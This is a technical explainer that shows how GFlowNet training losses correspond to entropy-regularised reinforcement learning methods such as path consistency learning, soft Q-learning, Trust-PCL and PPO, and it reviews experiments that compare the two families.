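The soft Bellman equations make this residual zero when π and V are optimal.

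To compare the two, use the corrected reward r(s, s′) = α log P_B(s | s′), let π be the forward policy, and set

V(s) = α log F(s).

Every term of the path consistency residual is then α times the corresponding term of the subtrajectory balance residual. Each loss is the square of its residual, so the path consistency loss is α² times the subtrajectory balance loss. If the stretch runs to the end of the trajectory, the agent also collects log R(x), and subtrajectory balance uses R(x)^(1/α) as the flow at x, so the factor is the same. Deleu and colleagues state this result as Proposition 3.2 and note that earlier papers, including the one that introduced trajectory balance, had already mentioned similarities between the two methods.

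We can check this in the running example at α = 1/2, where the flow at B is 4² = 16. Suppose a half-trained model gives s1 a flow of 9 and moves from s1 to B with probability 1/2, and the backward policy is uniform. The subtrajectory balance residual for this step is log(16 × 1/2) − log(9 × 1/2) ≈ 0.575. In reinforcement learning notation, V(B) = log 4 and V(s1) = log 3, and the reward of ½ log ½ cancels the policy term. The residual is then log 4 − log 3 ≈ 0.288, which is half as large, so the squared loss is a quarter as large.

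In practice, the factor α² only rescales the learning rate, as long as both programs parametrise the values the same way. The factor disappears when α = 1. Both losses can also be computed on trajectories from any source, so the match doesn't depend on how the data was generated.

Trajectory balance, introduced in 2022, uses the loss from path consistency learning, a 2017 reinforcement learning algorithm, but applies it to whole trajectories with a particular reward. The only value left to learn is then a single number, V(s0) = α log Z. That reward wasn't part of the 2017 algorithm. The GFlowNet papers contributed the backward policy, which in reinforcement learning terms is part of the reward, not the algorithm.

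Like Theorem 1, the match assumes a fixed backward policy. For a trained backward policy, Tiapkin and colleagues suggest a game in which one player chooses the rewards and the other looks for a good policy, but they leave the derivation to future work.

The correspondence also suggests a simpler network, in which a single Q-function supplies both the policy and the flow. Research on path consistency learning had already shown that this is possible, but Deleu and colleagues report that all earlier applications of subtrajectory balance used separate outputs for the two.

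### Detailed balance is soft Q-learning

With a stretch of one step, subtrajectory balance becomes detailed balance. Detailed balance is therefore path consistency learning on single steps, but it also matches soft Q-learning, which trains only a Q-function. The soft Q-learning residual is

Q(s, s′) − r(s, s′) − V(s′),

where V(s′) is the soft value computed from the Q-values at s′. Setting Q(s, s′) = α log F(s → s′) and inserting the corrected reward gives

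α [ log F(s → s′) − log P_B(s | s′) − log F(s′) ].

Since F(s → s′) = F(s) × P_F(s′ | s), the bracket is the detailed balance residual.

A detailed balance network usually outputs log F(s) and the forward policy separately, whereas a Q-network outputs one number per step. Tiapkin and colleagues close this gap with a technique from 2016 called a dueling architecture. It splits the Q-network into two streams, one for the value of the state and one for the advantage A(s, s′) of each step. The Q-values alone don't determine the split, since one can add a constant to the value and subtract it from all the advantages. To remove this ambiguity, they subtract the log-sum-exp of the advantages. At α = 1,

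Q(s, s′) = V(s) + A(s, s′) − log Σ exp A(s, s″).

The last two terms together equal log π(s′ | s), so the value stream outputs the log flow of the state and the advantage stream outputs the forward policy, as in a detailed balance network.

Tiapkin and colleagues list three remaining differences. Their soft Q-learning algorithm has a fixed backward policy, a replay buffer and a target network. The replay buffer stores past steps for the algorithm to learn from again, which changes the data but not the loss. The target network is a copy of the network being trained, and it supplies V(s′). The algorithm updates this copy only occasionally.

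With a target network, the gradient of the detailed balance loss treats the flow at s′ as a constant and changes only the flow and policy at s, rather than changing the flows at both ends of the step to make them agree. The losses therefore match exactly only if both methods treat the target in the same way. Target networks are not specific to reinforcement learning, however. In their comparisons, Deleu and colleagues used one for both detailed balance and soft Q-learning, refreshed it every 1,000 iterations, and used none for trajectory balance or path consistency learning.

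### Losses for problems with intermediate rewards

In Bayesian network learning, the agent can stop at any state s. At α = 1, the flow that leaves the construction process there must equal R(s), so

F(s) = R(s) / P_F(stop | s).

Substituting this into the detailed balance equation removes the state flows altogether:

R(s) × P_F(s′ | s) / P_F(stop | s) = R(s′) × P_B(s | s′) / P_F(stop | s′).

The modified detailed balance loss, from 2022, is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of the modified detailed balance condition. It needs a network only for the policy, because the flow through a state can be computed from the state's reward and the probability of stopping there.

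The same simplification works in soft Q-learning if the agent collects its reward as improvements along the way and gets nothing for stopping. The Q-value of stopping is then zero, so the softmax gives π(stop | s) = exp(−V(s)/α). The value of a state is therefore −α log π(stop | s), and one can write the soft Q-learning residual using the policy alone:

α [ log π(s′ | s) − log π(stop | s) + log π(stop | s′) ] − r(s, s′).

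With the corrected improvement rewards, this equals the modified detailed balance residual up to a factor of α and a sign, so the losses again differ by a factor of α². Here, however, the GFlowNet loss came first, in 2022. Deleu and colleagues introduced the policy version of soft Q-learning in 2024 and then proved the equivalence. The underlying algorithm was older, but no reinforcement learning program had used this loss before the 2022 paper, so the GFlowNet loss was not an existing one renamed.

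They also cover problems where the reward arrives in parts but not every state is a finished object. The GFlowNet loss for these problems, forward-looking detailed balance, trains the network to output only the part of the flow not accounted for by the rewards collected so far. This loss is the same as ordinary soft Q-learning with each partial reward given as it arrives, plus the usual correction.

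### On-policy trajectory balance is a policy gradient

Trajectory balance has a second counterpart in policy gradient methods, which directly change a policy's parameters to raise its expected return. The simplest one, REINFORCE, samples trajectories from the current policy and multiplies the gradient of each trajectory's log-probability by its return minus a baseline. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average.

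Take α = 1 and a fixed backward policy. Write q(τ) for the probability that the policy generates τ, and G(τ) for the return with the entropy bonus included:

G(τ) = log R(x) + Σ log P_B(s | s′) − log q(τ).

The value V of the policy is the average of G over its own trajectories. Changing the policy's parameters changes V in two ways, because both the trajectories and G depend on q:

∇V = E[ G(τ) ∇log q(τ) ] − E[ ∇log q(τ) ].

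The second expectation is zero because it equals the sum of ∇q(τ) over all trajectories, and the probabilities q(τ) always sum to 1. For the same reason, subtracting a constant from G in the first expectation doesn't change its value, which is why REINFORCE can use a baseline.

Now write Ẑ for the model's current estimate of Z. The trajectory balance residual is log Ẑ − G(τ), and the gradient of its square with respect to the forward policy is

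2 ( log Ẑ − G(τ) ) ∇log q(τ).

The gradient of the trajectory balance loss, averaged over trajectories sampled from the policy, equals −2∇V because the term with log Ẑ vanishes. Gradient descent on this loss is therefore, on average, gradient ascent on the value in the corrected problem, with log Ẑ as the baseline. Tiapkin and colleagues derive this from their formula for the value and an identity in *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2023) that relates the same gradient to a KL divergence.

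Once the policy is exactly right and Ẑ = Z, every trajectory has G(τ) = log Z, so the baseline makes each update zero. Without it, the updates would still average to zero, but noise from individual trajectories would keep changing the policy.

*GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends the identity to the training of Ẑ. The average derivative of the loss with respect to log Ẑ is 2(log Ẑ − V), so on-policy training moves log Ẑ towards V, the value of the current policy. Many policy gradient methods set their baseline this way. In the running example with a uniform backward policy, a policy that flips a fair coin at every choice has value 2.008, so Ẑ would settle at about 7.4 if the policy stopped changing. Ẑ reaches the true Z of 8 only when the policy is also correct.

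Niu and colleagues then build training methods on the identity. They give each step the quantity log P_F(s′ | s) − log P_B(s | s′), with the target probability R(x)/Z replacing P_B at the end. These quantities add up to log q(τ) minus the log-probability of τ under the backward process, and the average of that sum is the KL divergence that training should reduce. The signs are the reverse of those in the corrected reward, and the entropy bonus is now part of the reward. The reward therefore depends on the policy that collects it, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process. This formulation lets them use later refinements of policy gradients, such as limiting how far each update can move the policy.

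The trajectory balance loss also gives a policy gradient for the backward policy, P_B, but only on trajectories that P_B generated. If one samples an object, uses P_B to take it apart step by step, and computes the loss on the resulting trajectory, the expected gradient for P_B is twice the gradient of the KL divergence from the backward policy's distribution over trajectories to the forward policy's, for that object. Standard training updates both policies on trajectories from the forward policy or an exploratory version of it, so this identity doesn't apply there.

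### Why the gradient match fails off-policy

The derivation relies on ∇log q averaging to zero, which holds only when the trajectories come from q. If they come from anywhere else, the estimate of Z no longer drops out of the average, and the trajectories appear in the wrong proportions for a policy gradient.

The coin-flipping policy shows how much this can matter. Its probability of first moving to s1 is 1/2, but the correct value is 3/8, so training should lower it. The table gives the expected gradient of the trajectory balance loss with respect to the log-odds of moving to s1. A positive gradient means a training step lowers the probability.

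| Share of training trajectories through s1 | Ẑ = 8 | Ẑ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (on-policy) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3/4 (off-policy) | 0.31 | −0.73 |

Both estimates of Z give the same gradient on-policy, but off-policy a bad estimate reverses the gradient's sign, so the next step makes s1 even more likely. When Ẑ is far too small, every residual is negative, so each trajectory in the data contributes an update that raises its own probability. These updates cancel on-policy, but if three quarters of the trajectories in off-policy data pass through s1, the updates that favour s1 outweigh the rest.

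Off-policy trajectory balance is therefore not REINFORCE, but it is still a valid training method. The loss is still zero only when every trajectory in the data is in balance, and Ẑ improves during training. Recovering a policy gradient from such data would require weighting each trajectory by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the source, and these weights can be very noisy. The match with path consistency learning still holds because it compares the losses trajectory by trajectory.

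This also explains why the papers classify trajectory balance differently. Niu and colleagues group it with value-based methods, which can learn from data generated by any policy, while Tiapkin and colleagues present it as a policy gradient. Both descriptions are correct when the training data comes from the current policy, but only the value-based one also covers the exploratory data that GFlowNet training often uses. Reinforcement learning researchers found a similar overlap between soft Q-learning and policy gradients in 2017.

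### What happens if the gradient includes the sampler

The on-policy result also requires averaging the gradients of the individual losses. The average loss itself depends on which trajectories the policy generates, so differentiating it in full adds a second term, E[ L(τ) ∇log q(τ) ], where L is the squared residual. Standard GFlowNet training leaves this term out.

*Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, from October 2026, explains why including it would be harmful. Minimising the full average lets the policy reduce its loss by avoiding trajectories with large errors, without correcting them. The paper compares this to a game in which a GFlowNet and a separate sampler both minimise the loss, then considers a sampler that seeks out errors instead.

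The resulting updates are easiest to compare in policy gradient terms. Let a = G(τ) − log Ẑ, the amount by which a trajectory's return beats the baseline. On-policy, each method multiplies ∇log q(τ) by a different weight:

- 2a in standard trajectory balance
- 2a − a² with the full gradient
- 2a + a² with the sign of the extra term reversed
- 2a + a² if a is positive and 2a otherwise in the paper's own method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics

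With the full gradient, the weight becomes negative once a exceeds 2. The policy then moves away from a trajectory even though it already generates that trajectory less than about a seventh as often as the balance condition requires for the current Ẑ. Reversing the sign creates the opposite problem, because trajectories that are far too common also get a positive weight. The paper shows that this version can settle on a policy that violates the balance condition.

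Negative Reinforce Dynamics adds the extra push only for trajectories that are too rare. In an idealised model with exact averages and a freely adjustable probability for every trajectory, it has the same optimal policy as standard trajectory balance, and this is the only equilibrium of either method among policies that give every trajectory nonzero probability. The two methods also behave the same way near that equilibrium, where a² is negligible compared with a, but their expected gradients are not identical.

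### Relative trajectory balance is Trust-PCL

The remaining result concerns fine-tuning, where training starts from a pretrained model. This could be a language model that writes text word by word, or a diffusion model that turns noise into an image through many small denoising steps. Let P₀(τ) be the probability that the pretrained model generates the trajectory τ, and P₀(x) the probability that it produces x by any route. The goal is to favour objects with high rewards while staying close to the original model, so the target is

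P₀(x) × R(x)^(1/α) / Z,

where Z is now the sum of these products over all objects.

Relative trajectory balance, which Venkatraman and colleagues proposed in 2024 as an alternative to KL-regularised reinforcement learning, compares the new model with the pretrained one along a whole trajectory. Its residual is

log P₀(τ) + (1/α) log R(x) − log Z − log P_F(τ),

where P_F(τ) is the probability that the new model generates τ.

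KL-regularised reinforcement learning replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty at every step, equal to α times the KL divergence from the current policy to the pretrained one. It is widely used to fine-tune language models. Trust-PCL, a 2018 relative of path consistency learning, solves this problem and can learn from any data. On a whole trajectory, its residual is

log R(x) + α [ log P₀(τ) − log π(τ) ] − V(s0).

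Setting π = P_F and V(s0) = α log Z makes the Trust-PCL residual α times the residual of relative trajectory balance, so its loss is again α² times as large. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*. They argue that relative trajectory balance, presented as an alternative to KL-regularised methods, is itself one of them, so reports that such methods perform badly can only apply to particular algorithms or choices of reward.

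This theorem requires no correction to the reward, even when several trajectories produce the same object. Under the optimal KL-regularised policy, each trajectory τ to x has probability proportional to P₀(τ) × R(x)^(1/α). Summing over those trajectories turns P₀(τ) into P₀(x), which the target already contains. In plain soft RL, the same sum produces the unwanted factor n(x).

Suppose the pretrained model in the running example is the coin-flipping policy, which builds A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At α = 1, the fine-tuned model should build them in proportion to 1/4 × 1, 1/2 × 4 and 1/4 × 3, which gives probabilities of 1/12, 2/3 and 1/4. Plain soft RL produces the same probabilities on this graph. They were wrong when the target was R(x)/Z, but they are right here because the target includes the pretrained model's higher probability of building B.

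We can also see the pretrained model as supplying its own correction. Dividing P₀(τ) by P₀(x) gives a probability distribution over the trajectories that end in x, which is what a backward policy provides. Sampling from R(x)/Z with this method would require removing the factor P₀(x) from the target, and computing that factor means summing P₀(τ) over every trajectory that ends in x.

The policy gradient result also holds for relative trajectory balance, whose expected on-policy gradient is proportional to that of REINFORCE with a KL penalty. Deleu and colleagues note that the two differ only in the baseline. REINFORCE commonly uses the average return of the current batch, while relative trajectory balance learns a single estimate, α log Z, over all of training.

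They also write that every loss in the GFlowNet literature now has a counterpart in entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. The proofs that the losses are identical support this claim for the losses below when the backward policy is fixed, but they don't cover the common practice of training the backward policy alongside the forward policy.

| GFlowNet method | Reinforcement learning counterpart | What is the same | Conditions |
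|---|---|---|---|
| Any GFlowNet loss at exactly zero | Any soft RL algorithm that solves the corrected problem | Optimal policy | Same fixed backward policy |
| Subtrajectory balance | Path consistency learning | Loss, up to α² | Fixed backward policy, corrected reward |
| Trajectory balance | Path consistency learning on whole trajectories | Loss, up to α² | Fixed backward policy, corrected reward |
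| Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning, with a dueling architecture if flow and policy have separate outputs | Loss, up to α² | As above, and the same use of a target network |
| Forward-looking detailed balance | Soft Q-learning with partial rewards | Loss, up to α² | As for detailed balance |
| Modified detailed balance | Soft Q-learning written in terms of the policy | Loss, up to α² | As for detailed balance, and every state is a finished object |
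| Relative trajectory balance | Trust-PCL | Loss, up to α² | No reward correction |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | REINFORCE with log Ẑ as the baseline | Expected gradient, up to a factor of 2 | α = 1, fixed backward policy, no gradient through the sampler |
| Relative trajectory balance, on-policy | REINFORCE with a KL penalty | Expected gradient, up to a constant | No gradient through the sampler |

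## Do the two families of methods perform alike in experiments?

The two families mostly perform alike, provided the reinforcement learning method uses the corrected reward at the right temperature. In tests published since 2024, reinforcement learning algorithms set up this way have usually matched or beaten the standard GFlowNet losses. The 2021 paper that introduced GFlowNets reported that GFlowNets did better, but the reinforcement learning algorithms in its comparison were solving a different problem.

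### The 2021 comparison

Bengio and colleagues tested GFlowNets on hypergrids and on a task in which the model builds molecules from fragments. The reward in the molecule task comes from a neural network that predicts how well the molecule binds to a protein called sEH. Their baselines included soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. Both did worse than the GFlowNet, and PPO tended to settle on a few high-reward regions.

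Tiapkin and colleagues traced these results to the set-up. PPO ran with an entropy weight below 1, SAC adjusted its weight during training, and neither received any reward before the last step. With a fixed entropy weight α, the optimal policy in this set-up builds x with probability proportional to n(x)R(x)^(1/α). In the running example with α = 1/2, it builds B 76% of the time and A 2% of the time, when the targets are 50% and 12.5%. Better training would only have brought the policy closer to this wrong distribution.

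Zykova-Myzina and colleagues describe the 2021 version of PPO slightly differently, as having no entropy regularisation. Its optimal policy would then build only the highest-reward object. On either account PPO had the wrong target, so the 2021 result is weak evidence about how well reinforcement learning can sample when it has the right one.

### Munchausen DQN with the corrected reward

Tiapkin and colleagues then used the correct target to compare Munchausen DQN, a variant of soft Q-learning, with trajectory balance, detailed balance and subtrajectory balance on three tasks. All the methods sampled the same number of trajectories.

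The hypergrids had two or four dimensions, with high rewards near the corners and wide troughs between them. A peak cell had about 2,500 times the reward of a trough cell, so an agent that had found one corner had little to guide it to the next. The grids were small enough to compute the target distribution exactly, and the researchers measured how far the distribution of the last 200,000 samples was from it. When every method used a uniform backward policy, Munchausen DQN converged faster than all three GFlowNet losses.

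The molecule task was the sEH task from 2021, which has about 10¹⁶ states and between 100 and 2,000 possible actions in each. The researchers trained models with reward exponents of 4, 8, 10 and 16, then measured the correlation between the log reward of each test molecule and the log-probability that the model builds it. Munchausen DQN had higher correlations than trajectory balance and detailed balance. Its correlations were about the same as those of subtrajectory balance, or slightly lower at an exponent of 4. It also found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of the other methods. However, the researchers took the correlations for the GFlowNet losses from an earlier paper rather than measuring them in new runs.

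In the third task, the model fills in a string of 120 bits, one k-bit word at a time, in any order. The reward depends on the distance to the nearest of 60 hidden target strings. Munchausen DQN matched or beat every GFlowNet loss on rank correlation except at k = 6, where subtrajectory balance was ahead. It found more of the targets than detailed balance and about as many as the other two GFlowNet losses.

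The string task compares the algorithms but doesn't test the reward correction. With 8-bit words, every string has the same number of trajectories (15!), so soft RL at α = 1 would have the right optimum even without the correction. The hypergrid and molecule tasks are better tests of the correction because the number of trajectories varies between objects.

Munchausen DQN was also at a disadvantage because its backward policy was fixed, while GFlowNet losses can train theirs, which often speeds up learning. When Tiapkin and colleagues used the GFlowNet losses to train the backward policy on the hypergrids, subtrajectory balance became faster than Munchausen DQN in some cases, but trajectory balance and detailed balance remained slower. Training the backward policy with the Munchausen DQN loss brought no improvement.

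However, Munchausen DQN had advantages unrelated to its objective. Its replay buffer sampled steps with large errors more often, and it used the Huber loss, which limits the effect of extreme errors by growing linearly instead of quadratically once an error exceeds 1. To see how much these features mattered, the researchers removed both from ordinary soft Q-learning. Without them, it converged faster on two-dimensional grids but more slowly on four-dimensional ones. These features therefore can't explain all of Munchausen DQN's success, but they seem to help on harder problems.

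### Matched pairs of algorithms

Deleu and colleagues compared GFlowNet losses with their reinforcement learning counterparts on factor graphs, Bayesian networks and evolutionary trees, and report that the matched algorithms behaved similarly. Soft Q-learning and detailed balance can have identical losses, so a large gap between them in an experiment would point to a difference in the implementation.

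The proofs predict this result, so the experiment is partly a check that the programs implement the mathematics correctly. Small differences can still arise because two programs with the same loss may use different network outputs, learning rates or random seeds.

SAC has the same optimum as these methods but no matching GFlowNet loss, so there is less reason to expect it to learn at the same speed. In Tiapkin and colleagues' hypergrid tests, SAC converged more slowly than soft Q-learning in most cases, with the entropy weight fixed at 1.

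A misspecified reward also caused a reported failure of reinforcement learning in fine-tuning. The original paper on relative trajectory balance included a small test with a pretrained model whose samples form 25 Gaussian clusters. KL-regularised reinforcement learning appeared not to shift the samples towards the rewarded clusters. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 and attributed the failure to how the original experiment defined the reward. With the right reward, the KL-regularised methods performed comparably to relative trajectory balance.

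### Policy gradients with a better critic

By 2026 the more informative comparison was between value-based and policy-based methods. Value-based methods, which include the GFlowNet balance losses and Munchausen DQN, train flows or soft values to be consistent across the whole graph. Policy-based methods improve the current policy step by step, usually with a critic, a second network that estimates how well the current policy will do from each state.

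*Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) focuses on the critic. Its method, subtrajectory evaluation balance, trains the critic with the residual from subtrajectory balance while holding the forward policy fixed. In subtrajectory balance, the flow and the policy change together until both are optimal. With the policy fixed, the critic can at best learn that policy's value, which is the log flow minus a KL divergence for the rest of the trajectory.

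They tested it on three hypergrids, with sides of 256, 128 and 64 cells, and computed the exact total variation distance between the policy's distribution and the target. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of objects. They ran each method five times, for 2,000 iterations each time.

On the 256 × 256 grid, the new critic made policy gradient training faster and more stable than a standard critic did. Both policy gradient versions ended closer to the target than subtrajectory balance. On the grid with sides of 128, all the methods ended about equally close to the target, but the policy gradient versions reached that point sooner. On the 64 × 64 × 64 grid, they again did better than subtrajectory balance, and the choice of critic made little difference.

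Niu and colleagues also learned the structure of Bayesian networks with up to 15 variables, for which there are about 2.4 × 10³⁵ possible structures. On the larger problems, with 10 and 15 variables, the new method found the best graphs, judged by the average reward of its top 100. The two policy gradient methods converged faster than subtrajectory balance, which is a GFlowNet loss, and Munchausen DQN, the reinforcement learning algorithm from 2024. Only the policy gradient methods did well on an estimate of the distance from the target distribution.

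The estimated distance is more relevant to sampling than the average reward of the top 100 graphs, because a method that only maximises reward could also achieve a high average. When Niu and colleagues added a local search for high-reward graphs to their method, for example, its average reward rose but the graphs became less diverse.

### PPO with the entropy term restored

In June 2026, Zykova-Myzina and colleagues returned to PPO, which had done badly in 2021. PPO collects a batch of trajectories with the current policy, then updates the policy in K passes over that batch before collecting another. For each step, it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the step was than the policy's average from that state. The updates make steps with positive advantages more likely. PPO clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, so that moving a step's probability beyond a set limit brings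 no further gain.

The corrected reward alone isn't enough to turn PPO into a sampler. The entropy bonus contributes −log π_old(s′ | s) to the advantage of a step, where π_old is the policy that collected the batch. PPO normally computes advantages once per batch, so this part becomes out of date as soon as the policy starts to change. The correct objective at each state is

E[ A_old(s, s′) ] − KL(π, π_old),

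where the expectation is over steps chosen by the new policy π. The KL term replaces the old policy's entropy bonus with the new policy's.

In the running example, suppose the old policy chooses A or B with equal probability at s1. Under the corrected reward with a uniform backward policy, the advantages are about −0.35 for A and +0.35 for B. If we maximise the expected advantage alone, the best policy always chooses B. If we also subtract the KL divergence, the best policy chooses B with probability 2/3, as the correct sampler must.

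In practice, clipping stops the policy from going all the way to B, and the next batch brings new advantages, so omitting the KL term should do little harm when K is small. On their smaller tasks, Zykova-Myzina and colleagues found that removing the term made little difference at K = 4. At K = 16 and K = 32, the version without it stopped improving at a greater distance from the target, most visibly on the hypergrid.

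Clipping was also necessary. The KL term has a fixed weight of 1 and corrects the objective, but it doesn't keep the new policy close to the old one. Without clipping, training on the hypergrid was unstable at K = 8 and failed at K = 16 and above.

They compared the full method, which they call Ent-PPO, with trajectory, detailed and subtrajectory balance on six tasks. They also included VarGrad, which replaces the learned estimate of log Z in trajectory balance with one computed from the current batch, and TRPO, an older policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. They tuned the settings of every method. Most results are averages over only three runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

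Three of the tasks were small enough to compute the distance from the target exactly: a four-dimensional hypergrid, DNA sequences of eight letters, and small molecules written as strings. Even with K = 1, where Ent-PPO reduces to an ordinary policy gradient, it matched or beat every baseline. VarGrad was competitive on the two sequence tasks but failed on the hypergrid. Raising K made Ent-PPO learn more from each reward evaluation, and it kept its lead when the baselines also made several updates per batch.

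For larger problems, the researchers used two bounds on log Z. The lower bound is the policy's value in the corrected problem, and it falls below log Z by a KL divergence. The upper bound exceeds log Z by the KL divergence in the other direction, and estimating it requires trajectories drawn from the target. The two bounds are therefore equal only for a perfect sampler.

On the sEH molecules, Ent-PPO with K = 8 had the best lower bound, and its upper bound was well below those of the baselines. On the largest task, building molecules atom by atom and bond by bond in up to about 128 steps, trajectory balance and VarGrad matched Ent-PPO on the lower bound but had worse upper bounds, a sign that they were missing parts of the target. Ent-PPO and TRPO did best overall. The upper bounds on both molecule tasks are approximate because nobody can draw exact samples from those targets, so the researchers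 reweighted a fixed set of test molecules by reward.

The final task was the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which each site on a grid, here 16 × 16, has a spin of +1 or −1 and neighbouring spins tend to agree. A larger exponent β strengthens this tendency. The table gives the gap between the two bounds, calculated from the reported averages.

| Method | Gap at β = 0.4407 | Gap at β = 0.6 |
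|---|---|---|
| Ent-PPO, K = 2 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Trajectory balance | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Ent-PPO, K = 1 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| VarGrad | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| TRPO | 6.69 | 0.32 |
| Detailed balance | 101.46 | 216.29 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 149.76 | 227.56 |

Ent-PPO and trajectory balance perform almost equally well, although one comes from reinforcement learning and the other from the GFlowNet literature. The differences between trajectory balance and the other two balance losses are large, even though all three have the same optimum. Subtrajectory balance did worst here, but it was the best-performing GFlowNet loss in the 2024 molecule tests.

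### Why methods with the same optimum still differ

Noise in the updates is one cause. The simplest policy gradient, which on-policy trajectory balance matches on average, weights every step by the return of the whole trajectory. That return includes rewards collected before the step, which the step couldn't have affected, so leaving them out reduces the noise. Using a critic's estimate for the current state as the baseline reduces it further.

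Zykova-Myzina and colleagues tested these refinements one at a time on the three small tasks, keeping the objective the same. The two versions without a critic learned slowly and ended much further from the target than those with one. Replacing part of the observed return with the critic's predictions then improved either the speed of learning or the final result on two of the tasks.

The methods also depend on different learned quantities. Trajectory balance needs an estimate of log Z, and training is inefficient until that estimate is good. Detailed balance needs a flow for every state, and information about the final reward must travel back through the graph one step at a time. In a policy gradient method, errors in the critic mostly add noise and don't change the objective. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues attribute policy gradients' wide lead on their largest task to the task's scale, and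 suggest that these methods are better suited to particularly complex problems. They also regard estimating log Z as a significant obstacle on large problems, but it isn't always a serious one, since trajectory balance did well on the Ising model.

The source of the training data can matter as much as the loss. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) applies trajectory balance to a different kind of sampler for the same Ising model. At β = 0.6, the gap between the bounds was about 68 when the sampler learned only from its current trajectories and 0.14 with a replay buffer.

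Replay isn't always necessary, since Ent-PPO did well without it. Niu and colleagues also argue that deliberate exploration may not help a model match the whole distribution, even when it helps the model find high rewards. The training steps with the largest errors don't necessarily lead to the largest rewards, and which steps have the largest errors changes whenever the policy changes.

The handicap of a fixed backward policy now matters less. Niu and colleagues train the backward policy together with their critic, and this version performed best in their hypergrid tests. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues use a separate loss that makes the backward policy more likely to retrace the trajectories the forward policy has just produced. This sped up Ent-PPO on the hypergrid but made no difference on the molecule strings, where the backward policy can only choose which end to remove a symbol from.

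Some papers disagree because they ran their tests differently. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues found the critic from Niu and colleagues slightly worse than a standard one. But they trained it with one pass per batch, following the original method, and the standard critic with four. When they tested the standard critic, the number of passes mattered more than any other setting they varied, so the comparison doesn't show which critic is better.

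TRPO also did worse in their tests than in *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients*, the 2024 paper that first applied it to GFlowNets. They varied the network depth, batch size and grid size, but the reward in the troughs of the hypergrid made the biggest difference. The 2024 paper used 0.01 instead of the usual 0.001, which makes it easier to cross from one corner to another. With the higher value, TRPO converged much faster and came closer to Ent-PPO, though Ent-PPO still did better in every configuration they tried.

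## Where does the equivalence stop holding?

The equivalence fails when actions have random results. The target distribution may then be impossible to reach, and the two frameworks can lead to different policies. The equivalence depends less on the other assumptions. Researchers have extended Theorem 1 to graphs with cycles, and learning the backward policy changes the reinforcement learning problem without changing the target. But these results describe the optimum, and a trained network can be far from it.

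### Learned backward policies

Theorem 1 requires a fixed backward policy P_B, because changing P_B changes the step rewards. Reward shaping, the standard way to change rewards in reinforcement learning without changing the optimal policy, doesn't cover this case. It requires the total reward of every trajectory to stay the same, whereas changing P_B moves reward from some trajectories to others.

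Training the forward and backward policies together can be seen as a game in which one player sets the rewards by choosing P_B and the other looks for the best policy under those rewards. The game can be cooperative, because the value of a policy is log Z minus the KL divergence between its trajectory distribution and the backward-defined one, and both players can try to increase that value. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues, 2024) introduces a training method based on this joint problem.

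The method alternates between two steps. It first generates trajectories with the current forward policy and adjusts P_B to make retracing them more likely. It then updates the forward policy under the resulting rewards, using any GFlowNet loss or soft RL algorithm.

In the running example, suppose the forward policy moves to s1 with probability 3/4 and then flips a fair coin. It reaches B through s1 three times as often as through s2, so solving the first step exactly gives a backward policy that attributes B to s1 with probability 3/4. Solving the second step exactly gives the optimal forward policy for that backward policy. This new forward policy moves to s1 and s2 equally often and samples all three objects correctly, so training would finish after one round. Its value is only 2.014 under the uniform backward policy, but reaches the maximum, log 8, under the matched one.

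In practice, each step is a single gradient update, so convergence takes longer and needs a proof. Gritsaev and colleagues prove convergence if the backward policy stabilises and the forward policy's average shortfall from the best policy for the current rewards tends to zero. They conjecture that existing reinforcement learning algorithms can meet the second condition. The guarantee applies to the average of the trajectory distributions over all of training, not to the final policy.

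The separate backward loss seems to help the reinforcement learning methods most clearly. On a four-dimensional hypergrid with sides of 20, soft Q-learning and Munchausen DQN converged more slowly when their own loss trained the backward policy than when that policy was fixed and uniform. They converged fastest when the separate loss trained it. When the model built molecules atom by atom, the separate loss sped up the discovery of high-reward molecules in some cases. On the sEH task, which uses ready-made fragments, no way of choosing the backward policy clearly beat keeping it uniform. Gritsaev and colleagues suspect that the fragments already give the task so much structure that the choice matters little.

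Hu and colleagues prove stronger results for the GFlowNet losses themselves. They consider a fixed source of training data and a backward policy that is either fixed or trained with the same loss as the forward policy. Under their assumptions, the expected loss falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of updates, until it nears a floor that reflects errors no small change to the network's parameters would reduce. If the data cover the graph well, the sampling error falls in proportion to 1/√T towards its own floor, so reducing the error above that floor tenfold takes about a hundred times as many updates.

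Training both policies on one loss doesn't slow this rate, because all updates optimise the same objective. A separate rule for the backward policy, such as trajectory likelihood maximisation, can undo some of the progress. The proof then requires the backward updates to shrink faster than the learning rate, which falls as 1/t. If they shrink as fast as 1/t^1.5, the original rate still holds.

This is consistent with the slow hypergrid runs. The theorem assumes that updates follow the full gradient of the loss on average, but soft Q-learning with a target network treats part of the loss as constant. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their conditions still need checking for neural networks.

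### Random transitions

So far, each action has led to one certain outcome. Suppose instead that the agent has two actions, one that produces A or B with probability 1/2 each and one that always produces C. The rewards for A, B and C are still 1, 4 and 3, so the target probabilities are still 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8. Every policy produces A and B with equal probability, but the target requires B four times as often as A, so no policy can match it.

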